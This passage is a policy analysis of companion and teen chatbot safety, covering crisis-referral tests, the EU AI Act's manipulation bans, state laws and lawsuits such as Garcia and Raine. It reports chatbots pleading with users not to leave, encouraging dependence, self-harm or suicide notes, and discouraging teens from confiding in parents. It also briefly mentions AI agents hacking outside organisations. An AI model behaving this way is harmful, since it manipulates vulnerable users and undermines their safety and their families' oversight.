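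The institute also ran 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and growing up. Many answers were almost the same as before the launch. ChatGPT named a favourite colour, which is harmless, though the rules discourage suggesting that it has an inner life. More worryingly, when a teenager said their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when the risk came from another person, such as a stranger online, but seldom did so when the risk was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

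Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out that teenagers can also increase the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm in its settings. In the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, models trained to sound warmer made more errors, particularly with sad users. A setting may have a weaker effect than training, but OpenAI would need to test that before offering the setting to 13-year-olds.

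### Referrals in a crisis

Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the institute's mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers sent the prompts from the accounts of 13-year-olds before and after the launch.

| The reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
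| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The institute's headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four referrals, comes from the fourth row. A reply that only urged the teenager to tell an adult counted as a miss, so the finding does not mean that a quarter of these teenagers got no advice. The fall from 77 to 74 per cent is about six prompts and could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is harder to dismiss as chance, especially for depression, where they dropped from 63 to 3 per cent. Hotline referrals for suicide and self-harm fell from 88 to 77 per cent, while those for drug use rose from 4 to 58 per cent.

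The share of replies containing a question also fell, from nearly all before the launch to 13 per cent afterwards. The earlier questions were often safety checks, such as whether the teenager felt faint. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid prolonging conversations, which would be a sensible precaution against dependence in an ordinary chat, but a clinician needs to ask whether someone has already taken pills.

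These comparisons cannot show that the teen version caused the changes, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing. The institute also did not measure how often its testers agreed when they scored the replies. OpenAI told Fried that its own, larger-scale data showed more hotline information reaching users under 18 during the period. Both claims could be true, because the number of hotline messages can rise when more teenagers are in distress, even if each of them is less likely to get one.

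Broader tests suggest that chatbots have become better at responding to obvious crises. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of models released since May 2024. Newer models responded much better when the crisis was plain, but had more trouble when the user asked for a story or a roleplay about suicide. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that most were also too willing to help with farewell notes, even when the user's distress was apparent. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research that likewise found chatbots good at spotting distress but unreliable at directing people to help.

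OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave Transluce special access to compare their chatbot apps with their programming interfaces. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave it anonymised patterns from real chats, without the conversations themselves, to make its simulated users more realistic. None of their voluntary commitments required this much. A similar arrangement could settle much of the dispute over ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI could publish the share of teenagers' crisis conversations in which a hotline appeared, the share that led to an alert, and how long the alerts took. It has not released such figures for each safeguard, so parents must rely on either the company's assurance or tests on a few dozen accounts.

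## How laws turn the principles into duties

Laws can require companies to protect users and to report how well they do it, and can punish companies that don't comply. OpenAI promised its alerts to parents voluntarily, so it has not had to publish how often they reach parents. The European Union bans some manipulation by AI, but only where it causes or is likely to cause serious harm. New York and California instead require particular safeguards, such as a procedure for responding to suicidal users.

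### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act contains two bans on manipulation, which have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative or deceptive techniques, whoever the target is. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how it interprets both bans. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding. The EU's courts have the final word.

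Suppose a companion chatbot pleads with a lonely man of 45 whenever he says goodnight, telling him that it will be alone and that his leaving hurts. The company offers the chatbot in the EU, so the AI Act applies. To use Article 5(1)(a), a regulator would have to show a banned technique, a material distortion of his behaviour, and significant harm.

The man can read every word of the chatbot's pleading, so it is not subliminal. It could still be "purposefully manipulative" under EU law. Despite that phrase, the manipulation need not be intentional. The European Commission accepts that a model may learn to manipulate from its training data, or because manipulative replies get good ratings. The pleading could also qualify if the man sees what the chatbot is doing but cannot resist it. EU law therefore covers more than the definition some philosophers use, which requires manipulation to be intentional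 and hidden. The chatbot's claim to be hurt could count as deceptive too, even if a notice tells him that he is talking to a machine. The company has a defence if the behaviour was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions.

The technique must also appreciably impair the man's ability to make an informed decision, so that he does something he would not otherwise have done. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a chatbot's claims to be hurt kept people less than half a minute longer than a neutral farewell did, and that difference is probably too small to count. The case would be much stronger if he had stopped seeing friends in the evening because he felt unable to leave the chatbot. Regulators normally consider the average member of the group a system targets, but they can consider one person's situation when the manipulation is personalised, as it often is with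 companion chatbots.

Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Commission would consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how it accumulates, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. One of its examples of psychological harm is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. The ban does not cover a companion app whose human-like features only make it more engaging, provided it is not otherwise manipulative in a way likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. The pleading chatbot falls between these examples, so whether the ban covers it would depend on what happened to its users.

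Loneliness alone does not bring a person under Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act. The Commission does not count it as a "specific" social or economic situation because anyone can be lonely. The term refers to belonging to a group, such as migrants or people in extreme poverty. A lonely 14-year-old is still covered because of age, and a lonely person with a long-term mental illness may be covered because of disability.

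| What a regulator must establish | Lonely man of 45, under (a) | Lonely 14-year-old, under (b) |
|---|---|---|
| What the chatbot does | Uses a manipulative or deceptive technique: likely | Exploits a vulnerability due to age: likely |
| Effect on behaviour | Appreciably impairs an informed decision: doubtful if he only stays another minute | Materially distorts behaviour, with no separate test of informed choice: somewhat easier |
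| Harm | Significant, and caused or reasonably likely | The same test, but the Commission accepts less risk for children |

### Small harms to many people

A test of significant harm can miss a tactic that harms each user only slightly. The "one more thing" reply kept people in the farewell experiment for an extra 82 seconds. If it did the same to 10 million users once a day, together they would lose almost 230,000 hours a day. The Commission considers the number of people affected, but it also requires the effect on each individual to be "material and significant", so a large total cannot make up for trivial individual harms.

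The test works better for rare, serious harm. If one in 10,000 of those users became suicidal because of the chatbot, that would be 1,000 people, all significantly harmed. It would be difficult to show that the chatbot contributed. Regulators need only a plausible causal link, and they need not wait for the harm to occur. But a company is not responsible for outside factors it could not reasonably foresee or control, so it could point to a user's divorce or existing depression.

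There are good reasons to have a threshold. Advertisers, fitness coaches and novelists all play on people's emotions, and a ban without a threshold could cover a running app that makes users feel guilty for missing a day. Companies that face very large fines need to know what is forbidden, which is why the Commission says the bans should be interpreted narrowly. The threshold also allows some benevolent manipulation, and in one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot may use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking because the health benefit outweighs the temporary discomfort.

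Consumer law can deal with lesser harms. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices doesn't require significant harm, only that a practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision about a product. In separate guidance from 2021, the Commission counts continuing to use an online service as such a decision. A consumer authority could therefore find it easier than an AI regulator to act against the pleading chatbot. Leaving lesser harms to consumer law makes sense only if consumer authorities use their powers against chatbots.

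On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing that directive. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would turn the directive's main rules into a regulation that applies directly in every member state and add nearly twenty specific duties. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) reports that users could switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling. It lists social media, shops, streaming and games among the services covered, but not chatbots. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the proposal's ideas but leave open whether it would protect consumers adequately when AI agents are involved. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take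 positions on the proposal.

### EU fines and enforcement

A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, about what OpenAI earns, the maximum would be $3.5 billion. But for small and medium-sized companies, the Act sets the maximum at whichever figure is lower. A companion app company with a turnover of €10 million would face a fine of at most €700,000, which could be less than it gains from keeping users attached.

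National authorities enforce the bans, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. That case is unlikely to settle what counts as manipulation or significant harm, because it concerns hacking.

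Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 to add another ban, listed as the ninth on the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Since 2 December it has prohibited AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the maximum fine is the same as for manipulation. The ban could affect companion apps that produce such images, but it does not cover emotional pressure.

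### New York and California

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's, known as SB 243, in January 2026. The table summarises the main duties in each law as passed in 2025.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Systems that simulate a lasting human-like relationship, remember the user and ask unprompted questions about feelings | Systems that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship; exemptions include customer service and some games and smart speakers |
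| Notice that the chatbot is not human | All users, at the start and every three hours | Anyone who could reasonably be misled, and all known minors |
| Break reminders | None | Known minors, every three hours |
| Crisis protocol | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and referral to help | Measures to prevent content about suicide or self-harm, and referral to help |
| Sexual content | No rule | Reasonable measures to protect known minors |
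| Reporting | None | Annual figures on crisis referrals, from July 2027 |
| Who can sue | The attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day | People injured by a violation, for at least $1,000 per violation |

Both laws are easier to apply than the EU's bans, because an investigator can check whether a notice appears without proving that anyone was harmed. But a company could display a notice every three hours, let its chatbot beg the user to stay in between, and still comply with both laws. The reminders may also come too late for most people, since even the heaviest user in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged under half an hour a day.

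New York's maximum penalty of $15,000 a day could ruin a small company, but one with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every ten seconds. Private lawsuits in California could cost a company much more, since 10,000 successful claims at the $1,000 minimum would total $10 million. However, each person would have to show that a violation had injured them.

California's SB 243 gives companies duties towards minors only when they know that a user is a minor, which gives them a reason not to find out. *AI Chatbots* (2026), by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises the state's legislature, describes other weaknesses. Terms such as "reasonable efforts" are unclear, and no technical agency has the job of clarifying them. Many advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after lawmakers changed it at the industry's request.

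### The state laws of 2026

State lawmakers introduced about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and governors had signed 16 by the end of July, ten of which have specific provisions for minors. Several states, including Colorado, Georgia and Washington, modelled their proposals on SB 243. Most proposals combine notices, crisis protocols, limits on sexual content for minors and enforcement by the attorney general. Some also restrict manipulative design or unpredictable rewards for minors, which comes closer to covering the pleading chatbot.

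Virginia's legislature sent two bills to JCOTS for study instead of passing them. The House bill would have banned companion chatbots for minors if they were capable of encouraging self-harm, drug use or violence. A persistent user can get almost any language model to do this, so the bill could have banned nearly all companion chatbots for minors. The Senate bill defined chatbots more broadly and allowed fines of up to $50,000 per violation per day. It would also have required companies to try to alert emergency services within 24 hours if a user showed signs of a mental health crisis. With a detector as inaccurate as the one in the earlier example, more than nine in ten alerts would be false.

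JCOTS recommends that legislation cover all chatbots, because companion apps account for only a small part of chatbot companionship. It cites a survey in which 59 per cent of American teenagers used ChatGPT and 9 per cent used Character.AI. But specialist companions can be more dangerous to their users. In a study of simulated adolescent health crises, companion chatbots responded appropriately 22 per cent of the time, compared with more than 80 per cent for general assistants. A broad law with stricter duties for riskier features would take account of both findings.

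### Regulating design or content

Content rules restrict what a chatbot may produce, such as sexual messages to a child, while design rules restrict how it works, such as whether it remembers users, how easily they can leave and which settings they start with. JCOTS recommends targeting design. Its options include reminders every two hours for all users, an easy exit, and a default version that is less sycophantic, less human-like and incapable of romance. Adults could create an account to unlock more intimate features, which would be off by default for minors, with parental controls.

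Design rules suit harms that build up over a long conversation, in which no single reply looks dangerous. They may also be easier to defend in American courts, because judges applying the First Amendment are usually more suspicious of laws that single out speech for its content. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech, but users may have a right to receive it in any case.

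The distinction is less clear for chatbots than for social media. Endless scrolling is plainly a design feature, but a chatbot's "please don't leave me" is both a sentence and a way of keeping someone in the app. A state could try to avoid the problem by requiring the software to end the session as soon as a user says goodbye. That would stop the pleading without requiring anyone to judge the chatbot's words, but an exception for suicidal users would again require the company to assess what users had written.

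Turning off a chatbot's affection by default respects the lonely man's autonomy better than a ban would, because he can still choose an affectionate companion. But it protects him less, since lonely people may be especially likely to turn the affection back on.

### Federal bills and attempts to override the states

Congress had not passed a chatbot law by August 2026, according to JCOTS, though the House had passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act. That bill would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and to give minors crisis resources and a break reminder after three hours. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill, would go further by requiring age verification and barring minors from AI companions. The CHATBOT Act would stop companies from advertising a chatbot as if it had a professional licence.

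Another House bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, would require disclosures and break reminders for minors and block states from regulating the same matters. One national standard would save companies from following dozens of different laws and treat competitors in every state alike. But if Congress set a weak standard, states could not improve on it after learning which safeguards worked.

Broader attempts to restrain the states have had limited success. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order discouraging states from passing burdensome AI laws. The order cannot repeal state laws by itself, and it made an exception for child safety. JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors because of the exception, which may leave vulnerable adults with less protection.

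### China, Australia and the United Kingdom

China's internet regulator proposed much more direct rules on human-like interactive AI in December 2025. The draft would bar companies from aiming to replace users' social contact, control them psychologically or make them addicted. Companies would have to let users leave easily and stop the service promptly when asked, so a chatbot that pleaded with a departing user would break the rules. They would also have to remind users to pause after two hours, have a person take over if someone expresses an intention to die, and obtain a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. These provisions address the harms more fully than the American laws, but companies would have to monitor private conversations closely to comply, and the draft also restricts political content.

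Australia relies mainly on content rules and age checks. In September 2025, its online safety regulator registered industry codes that have applied to AI companions since March 2026. The codes require companies to keep minors away from sexual content and material that encourages self-harm or suicide, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. A company could comply even if its chatbot made a 14-year-old feel guilty for logging off, as long as the chatbot produced no such material.

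The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers some chatbots, including those that search the web or let users share content with other users. A chatbot that only talks privately with one user can fall outside it. In February 2026 the government promised to close this gap by extending the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers. That would help with some dangerous replies, such as encouragement to suicide, but not with a chatbot pleading with an adult user to stay in the conversation, because such pleading is not illegal content.

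### How each kind of rule changes a company's choices

| Rule | Effect on the company's calculation | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Makes a tactic unprofitable if the expected fine exceeds the gain | Regulators cannot prove harm, or the company finds a similar tactic |
| Design duty | Removes a feature from every competitor's product at once | The duty is vague, or a new feature has the same effect |
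| Disclosure | Costs little, and reduces revenue only if informed users leave | Users ignore the notice or already know what it tells them |
| Age limit | Removes revenue from minors and adds the cost of checking ages | Minors give false ages or move to less careful apps |
| Audit or reporting | Raises the chance that someone discovers a breach | The company chooses easy tests, or nobody competent examines the results |

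These rules work better together. In the earlier game between two companies, restraint became each company's best choice once the expected penalty exceeded 2. A fine of 20 with a 5 per cent chance of detection gives an expected penalty of only 1, but if audits raised that chance to 15 per cent, the expected penalty would be 3. Audits could therefore deter companies more than a larger fine written into law, if regulators had staff who understood the results. JCOTS notes that Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to oversee an AI law.

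Disclosure is popular with lawmakers partly because it is inexpensive and leaves users free to choose. But of these rules, it protects users least against emotional manipulation. People become attached to chatbots they know are machines, and in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and labels did not significantly reduce sales of sponsored books. Disclosure is more useful for someone who might believe a persona is a real person, such as the cognitively impaired man who set out to meet one.

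Age limits place the heaviest burden on people outside the group they protect. Adults may have to give up some privacy to prove their age. Minors can also lose access to advice and support. JCOTS cites a survey in which 13 per cent of young Americans, or about 5.4 million people, had used generative AI for mental health advice. Some of them may have no therapist, or no adult they trust. A ban could protect a teenager from a manipulative companion but also remove the only place where they had mentioned suicidal thoughts. Lawmakers can reduce this loss by restricting chatbots' romantic behaviour and pressure to keep chatting, while leaving information and crisis support available.

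### What is known about the laws' effects

JCOTS supports legislation even though it describes the available policies as untested. It argues that lawmakers waited too long for conclusive research on social media, while voluntary commitments largely failed and companies kept the relevant data to themselves. That is a good reason to start with rules that are easy to reverse and that produce information, but a weaker one for sweeping bans, whose harms to users are as uncertain as their benefits. JCOTS also proposes reviewing a new law's data after one year.

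California's reports will provide some evidence, but the number of crisis referrals is hard to interpret. It could rise because more users are in distress, detection has improved or more people use chatbots. It also leaves out users in distress whom the company failed to detect. Researchers could instead compare hospital visits for self-harm in states whose laws took effect at different times. That comparison would fail if companies applied the strictest state's rules nationwide, because users in the other states would receive the same safeguards.

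## What lawsuits have established about developers' responsibility

The first families to sue chatbot companies did so before New York and California passed chatbot laws, so they relied on older rules about dangerous products, negligence and deception. In 2025 a federal judge let most of one such case proceed, but the parties settled before trial. As far as public reports show, no court had held a developer liable for a user's suicide or delusions by early December 2026.

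### Four legal routes

An injured user or bereaved family in the United States can usually bring several claims at once.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Likely difficulty with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Defective product | A product's design or warnings were defective and caused the injury; there is usually no need to prove carelessness | A court may see the chatbot as a service, or its replies as ideas |
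| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care and caused an injury by breaking it | The company may have been unable to foresee the harm |
| Wrongful death | A wrong, such as negligence or a defective product, caused someone's death | Suicide usually has several causes |
| Unfair or deceptive trade practice | The company deceived consumers or treated them unfairly; a private claimant must also show a resulting loss | The user may have known that the chatbot was a machine |

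To prove causation, a claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the company's wrongful conduct, and that the two are closely enough connected for the law to hold the company responsible. The standard in civil cases is "more likely than not", which is hard to meet with statistics alone. Suppose a sycophantic chatbot raises the risk of a crisis from 2 in 10,000 users to 3 in 10,000. It causes one in three crises, but all three users would lose on this evidence because each could show only a 33 per cent chance that it caused theirs. Chat logs can give a claimant the evidence needed to win because they may show how that person's thinking changed.

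### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. She also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where both had worked. In her *Order* (2025), signed on 20 May, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida decided which claims could proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides whether they plausibly support a claim, so the court had not yet tested Garcia's account against evidence.

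Garcia alleged that Sewell started using the app in April 2023 and within months felt unable to go a day without talking to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from Game of Thrones. He withdrew to his bedroom, left the basketball team and paid for the premium version. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. Sewell's parents took his phone away, but five days later he found it and told the character that he could "come home" to it right then. It asked him to do so, and he took his own life moments later.

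In hindsight, "home" seems to mean death, but a language model continuing a love story might write the same reply to anyone. A case based only on that reply would have been weak. Garcia also complained about how the company had designed the app and whom it had allowed to use it.

Conway dismissed only one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. In Florida this claim typically requires offensive physical contact, and Garcia would also have had to be the target of the conduct or present when it happened. It was the claim that most directly concerned emotional manipulation, so its dismissal suggests that older law protects people better against the physical results of manipulation than against the manipulation itself.

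### Whether the app is a product

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product, which would have defeated the product liability claims. American courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products, and they have rejected product liability claims that blamed video games or Dungeons & Dragons for what players did. But a Florida court had treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product when an injured man claimed its design had distracted a driver.

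Conway similarly treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included a lack of age checks, no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and characters that stuttered or typed "uhm" like nervous people.

The line between design and content is hard to apply to a companion chatbot's declarations of love, as it is under laws that regulate design. A court could reasonably treat the model's trained tendency to be affectionate as design and each message as content, but Conway did not need to decide this.

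### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred all of Garcia's claims. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court had let a beer seller defend its customers' right to equal treatment. But the company first had to show that the chatbot's output was speech.

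Character A.I. compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Judge Conway replied that the company had not explained how the two were alike. Games communicate ideas, and she doubted that an LLM's output was expressive in the same way. She cited a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised in 2024 about whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to an LLM. Conway was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, but left open the possibility that it is.

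FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by a free-speech group, calls the judge's analysis cursory and notes that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from an American think tank, also criticises the ruling. These critics have a good point that users would lose access to ideas if a court restricted what chatbots could tell them about politics, whoever or whatever produced the words. But even if chatbot output is speech, some claims like Garcia's could still succeed, because the absence of an age check is not speech and the law already penalises some speech, such as fraud.

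### Foreseeable harm, warnings and Google's role

Florida law does not usually require anyone to prevent another person's suicide, unless they have custody of that person, as a hospital may. But people who create a general, foreseeable risk that they can control have a duty to reduce it. Garcia alleged that Google staff had warned that users might read too much into a language model's text, and that in 2021 Google had refused to release the founders' earlier chatbot, citing its safety policies. Conway ruled that such allegations were enough to establish a duty.

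Under this approach, developers today would struggle to argue that the general risk is unforeseeable. OpenAI has estimated that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning. Such figures could help claimants, which gives companies a reason to stop publishing them.

A failure-to-warn claim fails if the claimant already knew the risk. Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known its dangers, and Conway accepted this. Later families may find this harder to argue, because a parent who has read about Sewell's death knows something of the risk.

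Conway also let the deception claim proceed, partly because Garcia alleged that Sewell believed the characters were real. Such a claim would be less useful to the many users who become attached to a chatbot they know is a machine.

Conway allowed claims that Google had supplied a component of the app and knowingly assisted the company, although Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Garcia alleged that the underlying model came from Google and could not have run without Google's computing services. If later courts agree with Conway, a large supplier could be liable for harm caused by a small company's chatbot, which matters when the small company cannot pay damages.

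In early 2026, Character.AI settled several lawsuits over self-harm and suicide, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Garcia's was among them, and the court dismissed it in October. No appeal court reviewed Conway's rulings, and no jury considered whether the app caused Sewell's death. Goldman's legal blog post, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, had warned that early victories like Garcia's might give claimants false hope.

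Private arbitration can also keep such questions out of court. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), another mother accused Character.AI of pressing her family to arbitrate and then refusing to take part in the arbitration. She also said the company made her son give a deposition while he was in a mental health institution, against his clinicians' advice.

### Raine v. OpenAI and later private suits

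Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT, which he first used for schoolwork, became his confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and offered to help him write a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. If they can prove this, their argument that the harm was foreseeable will be stronger than Garcia's, because OpenAI would have had warnings about Adam himself.

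OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. In its response that November, it argued that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that he got around its safeguards, and that he broke its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's permission. It also said that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. This is evidence that a safeguard worked, but also that the system repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation. The argument about the terms of use seems weaker, since any company can foresee that some teenagers will ignore them.

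Many similar suits have followed. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count a dozen earlier complaints by the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners. A San Francisco court is handling many of these together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Families there are still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026).

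Causation is much harder to prove in some of these suits than in others. Mathias Habib died by suicide at 15. His family says that three months of conversations with ChatGPT had convinced him life was suffering. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) emphasise that he had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause. This helps to exclude other explanations, but the absence of another known cause is weaker evidence than a log of the chatbot changing his mind.

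A Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he already had and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. If OpenAI blamed his illness, he could cite a long-standing rule of American injury law that a defendant who wrongfully harms someone must pay for the harm even if a sturdier person would have suffered less. He would still have to show that ChatGPT made him worse, which is the effect best supported by the clinical evidence.

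Causation may be easier to prove when the injury is physical. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy have sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. Doctors understand how withdrawing such drugs can lead to seizures, so the dispute may centre on whether she followed the schedule and whether OpenAI should have stopped ChatGPT from giving that advice.

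A developer's responsibility is probably hardest to prove when another person commits the harmful act. A woman sued OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's defence that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone. Conway, however, required only a general risk, not knowledge of a specific plan. Courts will have to decide how much a company must know before it has to act.

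### The states' lawsuits

In January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI's maker and its two founders. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, describes passages that the state made public in October. The state alleges that in 2025 one chatbot insulted a user who was worried about their weight and advised them to starve, and that another encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. The circumstances and the users' ages are unclear. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour, though by then the company had added safeguards.

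Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states' main allegation is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The states cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents.

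Under many consumer protection laws, state officials have an advantage over families because they can seek penalties for a deceptive claim without proving that it led to a particular death. This gives specific promises some legal force. If a company tells parents its chatbot is safe for a 13-year-old, a state can test that claim. But a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), the company said that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or productivity. These figures describe typical teenagers and are weak evidence about the few who talk to it for hours. Fortune notes that all the alleged incidents may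 predate ChatGPT for Teens. If so, that product's safeguards might limit what a court orders OpenAI to change, but they would not excuse any earlier deception.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI's maker filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it sells its assets or reorganises its debts. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it would close the platform if it found no suitable buyer. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Colin Adams, attributed the bankruptcy under oath to high legal costs, the struggle to become profitable and investors' worries about lawsuits. He also said that 46 states and territories were investigating the company. Legal trouble therefore contributed to the failure, but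 his account does not show whether the business would have survived without it.

Two days after the filing, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale had to address unresolved safety and privacy problems. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists child safety, age checks and chatbots that pose as doctors among the states' concerns. Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) reports that thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia later set nine conditions for users' data, none of which appeared in the draft sale contract. The states say the data include chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors.

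Smirks and Pangs, backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, opened the bidding for the Character.ai app at $10 million and won the auction. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the winning bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration, and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. Character.ai announced that no accounts of users under 18 would pass to the buyer, which meets one of the states' main concerns, but adults' chats would still transfer with the app. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

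### Liability when a company cannot pay

A bankruptcy filing pauses most private lawsuits against a company. Injured people and other creditors then usually share what is left after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid. If $30 million remained for claims worth $300 million, each claimant would receive ten cents for every dollar owed. Buyers of a bankrupt company's assets usually don't take on its debts, so a new owner can keep running an app without being liable for harm it caused before the sale.

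A company that could not pay for all the harm it might cause has less reason to prevent that harm, even before anyone sues. Suppose a feature would earn a company $5 million but has a 10 per cent chance of causing $200 million of harm. The expected harm is $20 million, so the company should not release it. But if the company has only $20 million to lose, including the new profit, its expected loss is $2 million, which is less than the feature would earn. A company that already expects to fail has even less to lose. OpenAI reportedly held $130 billion in 2026, so a large judgment would be a more credible threat to it.

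Even so, lawsuits probably helped push Character.AI to end open-ended chat for minors in 2025. But the change came late. If Kentucky's allegations are true, the company's chatbots were still encouraging self-harm that year, after Garcia had sued.

Claims against founders and suppliers could deter people unaffected by the company's bankruptcy. In August 2024, before Garcia sued, Character.AI's maker announced a $2.7 billion deal to license its technology to Google, which rehired both founders. The two winning bids in the bankruptcy total about 2% of that amount. If only the company is liable, people who profited from a dangerous design may keep most of their gains.

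Courts can also order a company to remove a feature, which works even if the company can't pay damages. Lawmakers could require companies that make companion apps to carry insurance, as drivers must. Insurers would then have a reason to check an app's safeguards before anyone was hurt, although high premiums could shut out careful small companies as well as reckless ones.
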